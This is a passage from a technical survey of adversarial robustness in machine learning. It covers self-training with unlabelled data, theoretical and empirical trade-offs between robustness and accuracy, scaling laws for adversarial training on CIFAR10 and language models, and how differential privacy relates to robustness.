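Wrong guesses do little harm. If a third of the guesses are wrong, their contributions to the signal cancel those of another third, leaving μ/3 plus noise. The factor of 1/3 doesn't matter, because a halfspace depends only on the direction of its weights, and the noise is small relative to the signal when p and the number of unlabelled inputs are large.

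For a robust error of at most 0.1%, the guarantee requires 288·n₀r²√(p/n₀) unlabelled inputs with self-training, or 4·n₀r²√(p/n₀) labelled examples without it. With n₀ = 1, a million coordinates and r = 0.25, that is 18,000 unlabelled inputs and one label with self-training, or 250 labelled examples without it. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) independently proves a similar result for self-training from a single label.

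Unlabelled data do not remove the need for more inputs. A label can only add information, so the lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues applies to the total number of inputs, labelled or not. The unlabelled inputs also have to be relevant. If half of them are pure noise, the method of Carmon and colleagues needs twice as many relevant inputs as it would without the noise, and therefore four times as many in total.

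Experiments on images support the theory. Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled images to the 50,000 labelled ones in CIFAR10, used an ordinary network to guess their labels, and then trained a robust network on all the images. Under the strongest attack they tried, which could change each pixel value by up to 8/255, this network's accuracy was 62.5%. TRADES, the robust training method they built on, had reached 55.4% without the extra images. Standard accuracy also rose, from 84.9% to 89.7%. Self-training without robust training gave 96.4% standard accuracy but no robustness, so the extra images improved robustness only when combined with robust training.

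Experiments on SVHN tested how much the missing labels mattered, because that dataset includes 531,000 extra images with known labels. Adding these images without their labels to the 73,000 in the main training set raised robust accuracy by 4 to 10 percentage points. Restoring the true labels added at most one more point. Most of the benefit therefore came from the images themselves. Later researchers have also used artificially generated images.

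## Must a robust predictor be less accurate on ordinary inputs?

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, and the loss grows with the radius r of the changes allowed to the adversary. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) measured this on CIFAR10 in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, with an adversary who can change each pixel value by up to r.

| Radius r | Ordinary training: unaltered images | Ordinary training: under attack | Adversarial training: unaltered images | Adversarial training: under attack |
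|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 92.20% | 0.99% | 89.64% | 69.92% |
| 4/255 | 92.20% | 0.08% | 86.54% | 57.79% |
| 8/255 | 92.20% | 0.00% | 79.57% | 41.93% |

Training on equal parts ordinary and altered images gave a compromise between accuracy on ordinary images and robustness. At a perturbation limit of 8/255, the network's accuracy was 84.72% on unaltered images and 37.56% under attack.

The definitions do not require this loss of accuracy, because a predictor with no robust errors is also perfectly accurate on ordinary inputs as long as U(x) contains x. The loss could still be a property of the data, in which case no training method can avoid it. It could also come from having too few training images, or from the way networks learn.

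### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues describe a distribution on which robustness and accuracy unavoidably conflict. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first coordinate of x equals y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise. Every other coordinate is drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

Suppose there are 10,000 of these weak coordinates and η = 0.03. Each one matches the label's sign only about 51% of the time. Their average has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. But an adversary who can move every coordinate by 0.06 can shift that mean to −0.03y, so the average's sign is right only 0.1% of the time. The first coordinate is less accurate but much safer, because no change smaller than 1 can alter its sign.

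The theorem covers every classifier, linear or not. If the first coordinate is right with probability q and r is at least 2η, a classifier with standard error α has robust accuracy of at most

α · q/(1 − q).

For q = 0.95, the factor q/(1 − q) is 19. A classifier with 1% standard error therefore has robust accuracy of at most 19%, and one with 4% standard error at most 76%. At 5% standard error the limit is 95%, which a classifier reaches by using only the first coordinate.

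To prove this, Tsipras and colleagues consider an adversary who subtracts 2ηy from every weak coordinate, which gives those coordinates exactly the distribution they would have under the opposite label. An attacked input with label +1 and a correct first coordinate therefore looks just like an ordinary input with label −1 and a wrong first coordinate. A classifier that answers +1 is right about the attacked input and wrong about the ordinary one. The first coordinate is correct for 95% of attacked inputs but wrong for only 5% of ordinary ones, so each percentage point of standard error on such inputs adds 19 points of robust accuracy, compared with 1/19 of a point on the remaining inputs.

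More data cannot remove this conflict, because the theorem also applies to a classifier designed with full knowledge of the distribution. With η = 0.04 and unlimited data, a support vector machine (a linear classifier trained to have a wide margin) scores above 99% on ordinary inputs and below 1% under attack. Its adversarially trained version gives the weak coordinates no weight and scores 95% with or without the attack.

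Against an adversary who can change each coordinate by up to r, a coordinate helps a linear classifier only if its average agreement with the label, the mean of yx, exceeds r in absolute value. Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in real images when they trained linear classifiers to distinguish handwritten 5s from 7s. The ordinary classifier used even very weakly correlated pixels, while the adversarially trained one gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation. Ordinary training on only a few of the most strongly correlated pixels gave even better robustness than adversarial training.

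The conflict also arises for two Gaussian clouds when some coordinates are noisier than others. For a Euclidean adversary and independent coordinates, Kumano gives the weights of the classifier with the lowest robust error as

μ_i / (σ_i² + τ),

where μ_i is the signal in coordinate i, σ_i is its noise, and τ rises from zero as the radius grows. Suppose one coordinate has signal 1 and noise 1, and another has signal 0.2 and noise 0.1. Without an adversary, the best weights are 1 and 20, which favour the weaker but more precise coordinate and give 98.7% accuracy. An adversary with r = 0.5 reduces that to 1.2%. The best robust weights are about 0.54 and 0.23, with 71% accuracy under attack but only 86% on ordinary inputs. Kumano proves that adversarially trained transformers face this kind of trade-off even with unlimited data.

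### Classes that lie apart

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, reply that image datasets do not have this structure. They call a distribution r-separated if any two possible inputs with different labels are at least 2r apart. A classifier with perfect standard and robust accuracy then exists, because it can give each query the label of the nearer class. With two labels, it uses the sign of the score

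f(z) = (distance from z to the −1 class − distance from z to the +1 class) / (2r).

At an input labelled +1, the distance to the +1 class is 0 and the distance to the −1 class is at least 2r, so the score is at least 1. Moving the input by less than r changes each distance by less than r. The score therefore changes by less than 1 and stays positive. The same argument works for inputs labelled −1.

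On the six points, this rule puts the boundary halfway between 4 and 7.

Yang and colleagues measured the smallest distance between differently labelled images in four datasets, using the maximum norm with pixel values between 0 and 1. One of the datasets, Restricted ImageNet, is a subset of the ImageNet photographs grouped into broad classes such as dogs and birds.

| Dataset | Usual radius r | Separation needed, 2r | Closest training pair | Closest pair of test and training images |
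|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The SVHN figures leave out three of 73,257 images: two copies of one picture with conflicting labels, and one very noisy picture. Restricted ImageNet also had a few such cases.

The classes in the distribution used by Tsipras and colleagues are not separated at any radius, because normally distributed values have no bounds and the classes overlap. Their theorem also applies only when the radius is at least as large as the distance between the two class averages in each weak coordinate.

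However, a learner may be unable to find this perfect classifier, because the classifier in the proof measures distances to every input that could occur, and a learner has only a sample. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements therefore do not establish perfect accuracy on the underlying distribution. They conclude only that close pairs must be too rare to appear in the test sets.

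Separation also doesn't limit distances within a class. A new photograph of a dog can be far from every cat photograph in the training set and still be nearer to one of them than to any of the dog photographs. If all the images in a collection are far enough apart, separation holds for any labels, including random ones that no learner could predict for new images.

In practice, adversarially trained networks have difficulty with images they weren't trained on. Schmidt and colleagues had seen this mainly under attack, but Yang and colleagues found that it also happens with unaltered images. Their adversarially trained CIFAR10 network scored 99.8% on unaltered training images but only 83.5% on the unaltered test set. Ordinary training gave 93.8% on the same test set.

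Part of this loss was avoidable. Dropout, a standard method against overfitting, switches off random parts of a network during training. On SVHN, adding it to TRADES raised accuracy from 91.85% to 94.10% on unaltered images and from 54.37% to 62.41% under attack. The data therefore allowed higher accuracy on both measures than the network reached without dropout.

*On Continuity of Robust and Accurate Classifiers* (Barati, Safabakhsh and Rahmati, 2023) suggests that continuity is a different obstacle. Neural networks compute continuous functions, and the paper argues that it may be impossible to join classifiers that are accurate and robust in separate regions into one continuous function. Continuity cannot be the obstacle for r-separated classes, because the score f above is continuous everywhere.

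### How far the boundary moves

With unlimited data and a free choice of classifier, we can compare the most accurate decision boundary with the most robust one. Suppose x is uniform between 0 and 1 and has the label +1 with probability x². The threshold with the lowest standard error is where both labels are equally likely, at √(1/2) ≈ 0.7071. If the adversary can move x by up to r, the best threshold t satisfies

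1 − (t − r)² = (t + r)²,

so t = √(1/2 − r²). For r = 0.1 this is 0.7, a shift of only 0.007. The standard error rises from 19.526% to 19.533%, because labels near the boundary are almost a coin toss anyway.

Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) prove general bounds of this kind in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*. They bound how far a point that one classifier labels +1 can be from the region that the other labels +1. Within any bounded part of the input space, this distance is at most C√r, even if the most accurate boundary has corners, and at most Cr if that boundary is smooth. The constant C depends on the distribution but not on r.

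An earlier bound by Morris and Murray was of order r^(1/(p+2)). For r = 0.01 and p = 784 pixels, that is about 0.99, whereas √r is 0.1.

The proof assumes that both labels have continuous densities, and that one label becomes more common than the other at a steady rate away from the boundary. The example with one reliable feature does not meet the density assumption, because its first coordinate takes only two values. The example also uses a radius of at least 2η, while the new bounds are most informative when r is small for a fixed distribution.

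Similar bounds hold for finite samples, but only very large ones. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the sample size n must be of order r^(−3p/2) for the √r bound and slightly more than r^(−2p) for the smooth case. With r = 0.1 and p = 10 coordinates, that means 10¹⁵ and 10²⁰ examples, respectively.

### Too few examples

A small sample can also make robustness and accuracy conflict, even when a perfect predictor exists and the learner can represent it. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) show this in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* for linear regression, where the label is a number and the error is the squared difference between the prediction and the label.

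Suppose the correct weight vector is (1, 0, 1) and the adversary may add (1, 1, −1) to any input. This never changes the correct answer, because the dot product of the two vectors is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. The learner has one example, (0, 0, 1), with label 1. Many weight vectors fit it, and the learner picks the shortest, which is (0, 0, 1).

Training on the perturbed copy (1, 1, 0) as well, also with label 1, changes the shortest fit to (½, ½, 1). The first weight is now closer to its correct value of 1, but the second has moved away from its correct value of 0. If the coordinates are uncorrelated and their mean squares are 1, 9 and any third number, the standard error rises from 1 to

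1·(½)² + 9·(½)² = 2.5.

In general, adding perturbed examples lowers the standard error by

vᵀΣv + 2wᵀΣv.

Here v is the change in the weights, w is the correct weight vector minus the new one, and Σ is the matrix of mean products of the input coordinates. The first term is never negative, but the second can be. In the example, v = (½, ½, 0) and w = (½, −½, 0), so the terms are 2.5 and −4, and the standard error rises by 1.5. The standard error cannot rise if Σ is the identity matrix, or if the data and their perturbations determine every weight. Raghunathan and colleagues found that on CIFAR10, too, adversarial training reduced accuracy less as they added labelled images.

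Robust self-training, which Carmon and colleagues used to improve robustness with unlabelled images, can also prevent the loss of standard accuracy. In the regression version, the learner takes the weight vectors that fit the labelled data and whose outputs do not change under allowed perturbations, and picks the one whose outputs on unlabelled inputs are closest to those of the ordinary learner. In the example, this gives the weight vector (0.9, 0.1, 1) and a standard error of only 0.1. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited unlabelled inputs, the robust learner's standard error never exceeds the ordinary learner's, and its robust error equals its standard error.

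On CIFAR10, at a radius of 8/255, adversarial training alone scored 87.3% on unaltered images and 45.8% under attack. Robust self-training with 500,000 unlabelled images raised these figures to 91.8% and 58.5%. Ordinary training still scored higher on unaltered images, at 95.2%.

For some perturbations, robust training did not reduce accuracy on unaltered images. When the adversary could rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by about 10% of its size, robust training raised accuracy under attack from 0.2% to 73.9% and accuracy on unaltered images from 94.6% to 95.0%. A good image classifier should ignore small rotations even without an adversary, so training on them teaches it something useful.

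### When more data widens the gap

In their own experiments, however, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved accuracy on unaltered images when there were few training images, particularly of handwritten digits. Adversarial training fell behind ordinary training only as the training set grew.

Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) prove in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* that the gap can widen in this way for two Gaussian clouds. Both learners choose weights between −1 and 1. The ordinary learner maximises the average score y(w·x), and the robust learner maximises the average score under attack. For each coordinate, the ordinary learner averages yx over the training data and sets the weight to the sign of that average, 1 or −1. The best robust weight is the same if the average exceeds r in absolute value, and 0 otherwise.

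The table gives the expected score on unaltered inputs for a single coordinate with signal 1 and noise 2.

| Training examples | Ordinary learner | Robust learner, r = 0.9 | Robust learner, r = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| 16 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.06 |

At r = 0.9, the gap between the learners grows from 0.17 to 0.38 as training data increases, then shrinks to 0.06. The ordinary learner needs only the sign of the signal, while the robust one has to determine whether the signal exceeds r. At r = 1.1, the gap keeps growing because more data gives the robust learner stronger evidence that the coordinate is unsafe to use.

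These results concern the average score, which can fall while accuracy barely changes. If thousands of coordinates are equally useful, a learner that ignores 40% of them loses 40% of its average score but may still label nearly every input correctly.

*The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (Min, Chen and Karbasi, 2020) therefore also studies classification errors, using a deliberately simple model. The inputs lie in N columns, each containing one input at height m with the label +1 and one at height −m with the label −1. The learner draws a stepped boundary that moves away from height 0 only in response to the training data.

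If r is greater than 2m, the boundary has to drop below −m to protect an input labelled +1, so the learner gets the other input in that column wrong. The reverse happens when it protects an input labelled −1. The learner therefore misclassifies one of the two inputs in every column that appears in the training data. With ten columns, the standard error is 0 before training, about 33% on average after ten examples, and close to 50% after many more.

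The adversary in this model can move an input past the nearest input with the opposite label. In the image datasets that Yang and colleagues measured, images with different labels are too far apart for this at the usual radii, so the model gives no reason to expect more photographs to reduce accuracy.

### Balancing the two errors

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the robust error into two parts:

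R(h) = P[h(x) ≠ y] + P[h(x) = y, but some z in U(x) has h(z) ≠ y].

The first part is the standard error. The second is the boundary error, which counts inputs that the predictor labels correctly but that lie too close to its decision boundary. For the threshold at 4.5 on the six points, all of the robust error is boundary error. A predictor that always outputs −1 has a standard error of 1/2 and a boundary error of 0.

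Their method, TRADES, replaces both parts with smooth quantities that training can minimise. For each training example, it adds the ordinary loss at x to β times the largest difference between the network's outputs at x and at any z in U(x). A larger β puts more weight on keeping the outputs stable. Standard adversarial training uses only the loss at the altered input, so it has no such setting.

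Accuracy under attack can rise with little loss of accuracy on unaltered images, or both can fall together. When Yang and colleagues raised β from 1 to 6 on CIFAR10, accuracy under attack rose from 43.7% to 48.6%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 85.0% to 84.5%. In a small network for MNIST, the same increase lowered accuracy under attack from 96.6% to 93.7% and accuracy on unaltered images from 99.3% to 97.5%.

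### The cost in published models

Papers on robust networks often omit the accuracy that a similar network achieves with ordinary training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) adds this comparison for 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, a public ranking that tests robust models with AutoAttack. The baselines come from published results rather than new training runs. They include the best standard accuracy reported for the dataset and the standard accuracy of the same or a similar architecture.

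The table shows, in percentage points, how much less accurate the robust models are on average than these baselines on unaltered images. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Dataset and radius | Models | Behind the best standard model | Behind a matched architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, 0.5 (Euclidean) | 20 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 (9 models) |
| CIFAR10, 8/255 per pixel value | 98 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 (41 models) |
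| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel value | 30 | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 (30 models) |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel value | 38 | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 (10 models) |

Comparing similar architectures removes much of the gap to the best standard model, so that gap partly reflects weaker networks. But of the 184 models for which Bunzel found a baseline, 94 were compared with a related architecture because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. The largest gap, for CIFAR-100, is the most uncertain, as only 10 of its 38 matches are exact. Differences in training data and methods also affect the comparison. For example, about a quarter of the CIFAR-10 models in the 8/255 group used extra data.

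Two robust models exceeded their matched baselines by about 0.4 points each. In the 8/255 group for CIFAR10, MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, had the smallest gap to the best standard model, at 4.3 points.

The averages include early models, so they overstate how much accuracy newer methods lose. Robust models published in 2019 averaged 62.6% accuracy on unaltered ImageNet images, and those published in 2024 averaged 77.4%. The best standard accuracy rose from 87.5% to 91.0% over the same period, so the gap shrank from about 25 points to 14.

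## How much data and computation do robust neural networks need in practice?

Published networks have become much more robust since 2017. On CIFAR10, with changes of up to 8/255 to each pixel value, Mądry and colleagues originally reported 46% accuracy under attack. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) gives 44% for the same work, which is the figure on RobustBench. The highest figure in Bunzel's comparison of July 2026 is 75.28%. Much of the increase came from training on more images, most of them artificial.

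### From 44% to 75%

Carmon and colleagues (2019) improved robustness with 500,000 extra photographs. Gowal and colleagues (2021) instead used images from a generative model, and Wang and colleagues (2023) used 50 million images from a better one. These generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until an image appears.

Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, measured how much generated images contribute to robustness. They adversarially trained a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of small patches, on different mixtures of original and generated images. This comparison used 40-step projected gradient descent, a weaker attack than AutoAttack.

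| Share of generated images | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.2% | 56.9% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
| 100% | 94.4% | 73.6% |

Generated images added about 17 percentage points to both measures. If the generator learned only from the 50,000 CIFAR10 training images, then the generator and classifier together used no other data. The gain would then mean that adversarial training on the original images alone makes poor use of them.

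Later gains came from larger training runs and changes to the networks. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a WideResNet, a common type of convolutional network, on 500 million samples, most of them generated. Wu and colleagues raised their transformer's accuracy under AutoAttack from 71.31% to 74.97% by making it larger and training it five times as long.

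*MeanSparse* (2024) describes a change to networks that have already been adversarially trained. The method computes the mean and standard deviation of each internal feature over the training set, then replaces values close to the mean with the mean, so that small variations caused by an attack do not reach the next layer. The network with 75.28% accuracy uses this method and has the same architecture as Bartoldson and colleagues' best network.

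| Year | Work | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Mądry and colleagues | 44% | Training on a multi-step attack |
| 2021 | Gowal and colleagues | 63.58% | Generated images |
| 2023 | Wang and colleagues | 70.69% | Better generated images |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 73.71% | More images and a better choice of network size |
| 2024 | *MeanSparse* | 75.28% | Filtering of internal features |
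| 2025 | Wu and colleagues | 74.97% | Vision transformer and longer training |

*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) trains a classifier on diffusion-generated images and also teaches it internal features that resemble those of a diffusion model. The combination consistently improved robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

### Robust overfitting

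Training for longer on the same images can make a network less robust. As adversarial training continues, the robust error on the training images keeps falling, but the robust error on test images eventually starts to rise. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) credits this finding, called robust overfitting, to Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020).

A common remedy for robust overfitting is early stopping, which keeps the version of the network that performs best on images held out from training. Wang and colleagues, for example, set aside 1,024 training images and attacked them after every epoch. Wu and colleagues instead used the final version of each network. Their smaller transformer, trained with 50 million generated images, still improved from 71.31% to 72.52% when they extended training from 2,000 to 6,000 epochs. This suggests that a large supply of different images delays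 or prevents robust overfitting.

Prach and Lampert tested whether robust networks perform poorly because they are too small to fit the data. They trained 1-Lipschitz networks, whose outputs never change by more than their inputs do, for 3,000 epochs on CIFAR10. One network reached almost perfect certified accuracy on the training images even at a Euclidean radius of 1, about seven times the usual 36/255. It did much worse on test images at every radius, so it was large enough to fit the training data but generalised poorly.

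### How much each doubling of the data adds

Prach and Lampert measured the effect of more data by training networks on subsets of CIFAR10, with more epochs for smaller subsets to keep the total computation constant. Each doubling of the number of images raised certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 by about 5 percentage points. At that rate, 30 more points would take six doublings, or 64 times as many images. The actual number would probably be higher, because on MNIST the gains shrank as certified accuracy approached 100%.

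Extra computation on the same images helped much less, and its benefit levelled off. The type of network also mattered little. With long enough training, a plain fully connected network was about as robust as a convolutional one, although convolutional networks have a clear advantage in ordinary image recognition.

Prach and Lampert also construct a problem that shows how much data robustness can require. The first p − 1 coordinates of an input are each 1 or −1 at random, and an arbitrary rule assigns a label to each of their 2^(p−1) combinations. The last coordinate is tiny but has the same sign as the label, so an ordinary classifier can read the label from it without any training data. But an adversary can set that coordinate to zero, so a robust classifier has to learn the arbitrary rule. With p = 21 there are about a million combinations, and 10,000 examples cover at most 1% of them,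 so the learner can only guess on the rest.

This agrees with the 2026 worst-case bounds. The class of all such rules has VC dimension 2^(p−1), so ordinary learning would need just as much data if the last coordinate were missing.

CIFAR10 has a milder version of the same structure. Prach and Lampert split the images into 3,072 principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. The components after the first 512 contain only about 2% of the variation, yet an ordinary network trained on them alone classified about 85% of test images correctly. The first 16 contain about 72%, but a network trained on them classified only about 43% correctly.

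Prach and Lampert combined those 16 components with the ones after the first 512. Ordinary training on this data reached 86% accuracy, but robust training reached only 35% certified accuracy. Much of what helps an ordinary network on CIFAR10 is therefore too faint for a robust network to use.

### Scaling laws for adversarial training

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a network's performance from its size, its training data or the computation used. Debenedetti and colleagues adversarially trained 320 networks on CIFAR10. They varied the network size from 36 to 266 million parameters, along with the loss, the number of attack steps and the length of training. Some of the runs also used a million generated images.

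They divided the range of computation into 19 intervals, took the most robust network in each, and found that its accuracy was roughly proportional to

(computation)^0.01.

With an exponent of 0.01, ten times as much computation multiplies accuracy by only about 1.023, which would raise it from 60% to 61.4%. Electricity use grew almost in proportion to computation.

The law describes the training methods in the experiment, so it is a poor guide to what better methods can achieve. The best of the 320 networks reached 60.14%. If the law held, reaching 71% would take more than ten million times as much computation, but others had already reached 71% in 2023 with more and better generated images. Debenedetti and colleagues themselves found that generated data was among the strongest predictors of robustness. They also got only 59.92% with the same settings that gave Gowal and colleagues 63.58%,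 so small details of the training procedure may matter.

Bartoldson and colleagues included the amount and quality of generated data in their scaling laws. Their 238 training runs covered eight WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters and datasets of 5 to 100 million generated images, with almost every image used only once. Seven generator settings produced images of different quality, with Fréchet inception distances (FIDs) from 35.54 to 1.65. This quality measure compares the statistics of generated and real images and is 0 when they match.

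One of their formulas for the loss under attack is

A/N^a + B/n^b + E,

where N is the number of parameters and n is the number of training images. The constants A, B, E, a and b come from fitting the formula to the results, and B and E also depend on image quality. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data. It is 0.56 for images with an FID of 1.76 and 0.48 for perfect ones.

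Adversarial training takes much more computation than ordinary training because the attack runs on every training image. An ordinary training step takes about as much computation as three evaluations of the network. With a ten-step attack and the TRADES loss, a step takes as much as about 27 evaluations, of which 21 are for the attack and six are for the loss and the update.

The formula also shows how to divide a fixed amount of training computation between network size and dataset size. With good images, the two should grow at nearly the same rate, so 100 times as much computation should go to a network about nine times as large, trained on about 11 times as many images. By this standard, Wang and colleagues' network was too large for the computation used to train it. With the same amount of computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million parameters instead of 267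 million and reached 71.59% robust accuracy instead of 70.69%.

### A forecast limit near 90%

In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues forecast that robust accuracy on CIFAR10 would level off near 90%, even with perfect generated images and unlimited computation. Reaching human performance by scaling alone would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of the time. Their own best network took more than 10²¹ operations.

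To find out why there might be a limit, three members of the team classified the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong. Assuming people would classify all the other attacked images correctly, average human accuracy on the full set is 90.46%. The three scored about 25 percentage points higher on average on the same images before the attack, so the small size and poor quality of the photographs explain only part of their errors.

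With the help of GPT-4's answers, the team judged 727 of the attacked images invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. In 39% of these, the attack had made the image look like a different object, and most of the human participants gave the same wrong answer as the network. Without the invalid images, the network's accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and estimated human accuracy rises to 96.46%.

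The usual definition of robust error assumes that the original label stays correct throughout U(x), which is not true of these images. Yang and colleagues found that CIFAR10 images with different labels are much more than 2 × 8/255 apart, but they measured distances between unaltered photographs. An altered photograph can look like a bird even if no unaltered photograph of a bird is nearby.

The human estimate is close to the forecast limit, but it comes from only three people, all involved in the research. Later results have not tested the limit either, since 75.28% is still far below it. But they show that changing the architecture and adjusting the network after training can add a percentage point or more without the extra computation that a scaling law for one type of network would predict.

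### The law of robustness

Theory also suggests that robust networks need to be large. Fitting n noisy examples takes about n parameters, but Bubeck and Sellke proved in 2021 that fitting them smoothly takes about n·p, where p is the number of input coordinates. Smoothly here means with a small Lipschitz constant L, bounded over all inputs rather than only in a ball around one of them. For CIFAR10, n·p is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million.

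The theorem assumes that the labels contain noise and that the training error is below the noise level, so the function must have memorised some of the noise. It also assumes isoperimetry, which means that smooth functions of a random input rarely stray far from their average. For a function with Lipschitz constant L, the probability of a deviation of at least t is at most

2e^(−pt²/(2cL²)),

where c depends on the distribution. Suitably scaled Gaussian inputs have this property.

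The product n·p comes from a rough counting argument. To memorise noise, a function has to deviate from its average in the right direction on many independent examples. For one fixed function with Lipschitz constant L, the probability of this is about e^(−np/L²), ignoring constants. A network with N parameters can represent roughly e^N noticeably different functions, so one of them is likely to fit the noise only if N is at least of order np/L². This means L must be at least of order √(np/N).

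The law does not apply directly to every robust classifier. Networks trained on hundreds of millions of generated images, each used only once, may not memorise any label noise. The relevant p can also be smaller than the number of pixel values if natural images occupy only a lower-dimensional part of the input space.

Another difficulty is that a classifier outputs labels, which jump from one value to another. The Lipschitz constant of its underlying scores is not informative either, because it depends on how the scores are scaled. In *The Price of Robustness* (2026), von Berg, Fono and colleagues therefore replace L with the average distance from an input to the decision boundary, which they call class stability. For a finite class of classifiers on isoperimetric inputs, they prove that any classifier whose training error is clearly below the lowest true error in the class has a stability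 of at most order

√(N/(np)) or 1/√p, whichever is larger.

Here N is the logarithm of the number of classifiers. It stands in for the number of parameters and must be at least n. If N is close to n, the typical distance to the boundary is therefore at most of order 1/√p. To keep this distance from shrinking as p grows, N must be of order n·p. Von Berg and colleagues prove a similar result for infinite classes by dividing the average size of the score by its Lipschitz constant.

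In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR10, where every network fitted at least 99% of the training images, wider networks were more stable. This supports the general direction of the law but not the specific threshold n·p. The fully connected networks classified only about half of the CIFAR10 test images correctly, and the measured distances come from attacks, so they are only upper bounds on the true distances.

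Having enough parameters does not guarantee a low robust error on new inputs. More and colleagues examine this for predictors that output a number and have squared error as their loss. Suppose the average squared error on unaltered training examples is a and the noise in the labels has variance σ². An attack of radius r can change an output by at most Lr, so the robust training loss is at most (√a + Lr)². The robust loss on new examples is at least σ², because no predictor can anticipate noise. The gap between the two is therefore at least

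σ² − (√a + Lr)².

With σ² = 0.25, a = 0.04 and Lr = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16. So a smooth function that has memorised noise can look robust on its training data but still do badly on new data.

More and colleagues also derive a lower bound on L of order n^(1/p), which holds without isoperimetry. For CIFAR10, n^(1/p) is about 1.004, so the bound barely grows with the number of images. For predictors with a small robust loss, the bound also depends on r. Neither version includes the number of parameters, and the paper reports no experiments, so the paper does not establish how many parameters a network needs for low robust test error.

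### Evidence from language models

Relative to their original training computation, larger language models can need less computation for adversarial training to reach a given level of robustness. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measured this on spam classifiers built from Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes. Adversarial training had to bring the attack's success rate down to 10% or less and keep it there at the next check, without changing accuracy on unaltered text by more than two percentage points. The measured computation included the search for adversarial examples.

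This computation was a smaller share of pretraining computation for larger models, but the total amount can still be larger because larger models take more computation to pretrain. No model of any size met the target when it was trained against a weaker attack than the one used in the test.

Adversarial training also made the effect of scale more predictable in search systems. *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* (2025) studied language models that find relevant passages for a query. No scaling law accurately described their robustness to manipulated text until they were adversarially trained, which also made them more robust at every model and dataset size.

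Using more computation at test time can also improve robustness. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) tested models that process both images and text on 200 images and adversarially altered versions of them. Asking the models to reason step by step before classifying an image improved accuracy on the altered versions. The paper hypothesizes that such reasoning mainly helps models that already have some robustness from training.

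## Does a privacy guarantee make a predictor robust, or robustness make it private?

Privacy for training examples does not imply robustness to altered queries, or vice versa. Robustness to corrupted training data is a third guarantee that resembles both.

| Guarantee | What may change | What must stay nearly the same |
|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy for training data | One training example, by any amount | The probability of every possible output of the learner |
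| Robustness to corrupted training data | A limited number of training examples, by any amount | The accuracy of what the learner outputs |
| Test-time robustness | The query, by up to r | The predicted label |

### Private but fragile, robust but not private

A learner that ignores its training data is perfectly private, with ε and δ both 0. Suppose it always outputs the same classifier, which labels the six points 1, 2, 4, 7, 9 and 10 correctly but labels all other numbers +1 if they are below 5.5 and −1 otherwise. The classifier's standard error on the six points is 0, but its robust error is 100% for every positive radius.

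Learners that use their data can fail in the same way. Further computation on a differentially private output (post-processing) keeps the same ε and δ, as long as it does not use the data again. We can therefore take an accurate private learner of halfspaces and flip its classifier's label at every point with all-rational coordinates, without weakening the privacy guarantee. If inputs have a continuous distribution, a random input has probability zero of landing on such a point, so standard accuracy stays the same. But every ball around an input, however small, contains such points, so an adversary can fool the classifier on almost every input.

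In the other direction, a nearest-neighbour classifier can be robust without any privacy. It stores the training examples, so anyone who receives the classifier also receives all the records. It gives each query the label of the closest example. Suppose that inputs with different labels are at least 10 apart, and that every new input has a training example of its own class within distance 3. If an adversary moves the input by 3, that example is still within 6 and every example of the other class is at least 7 away, so the predicted label cannot change.

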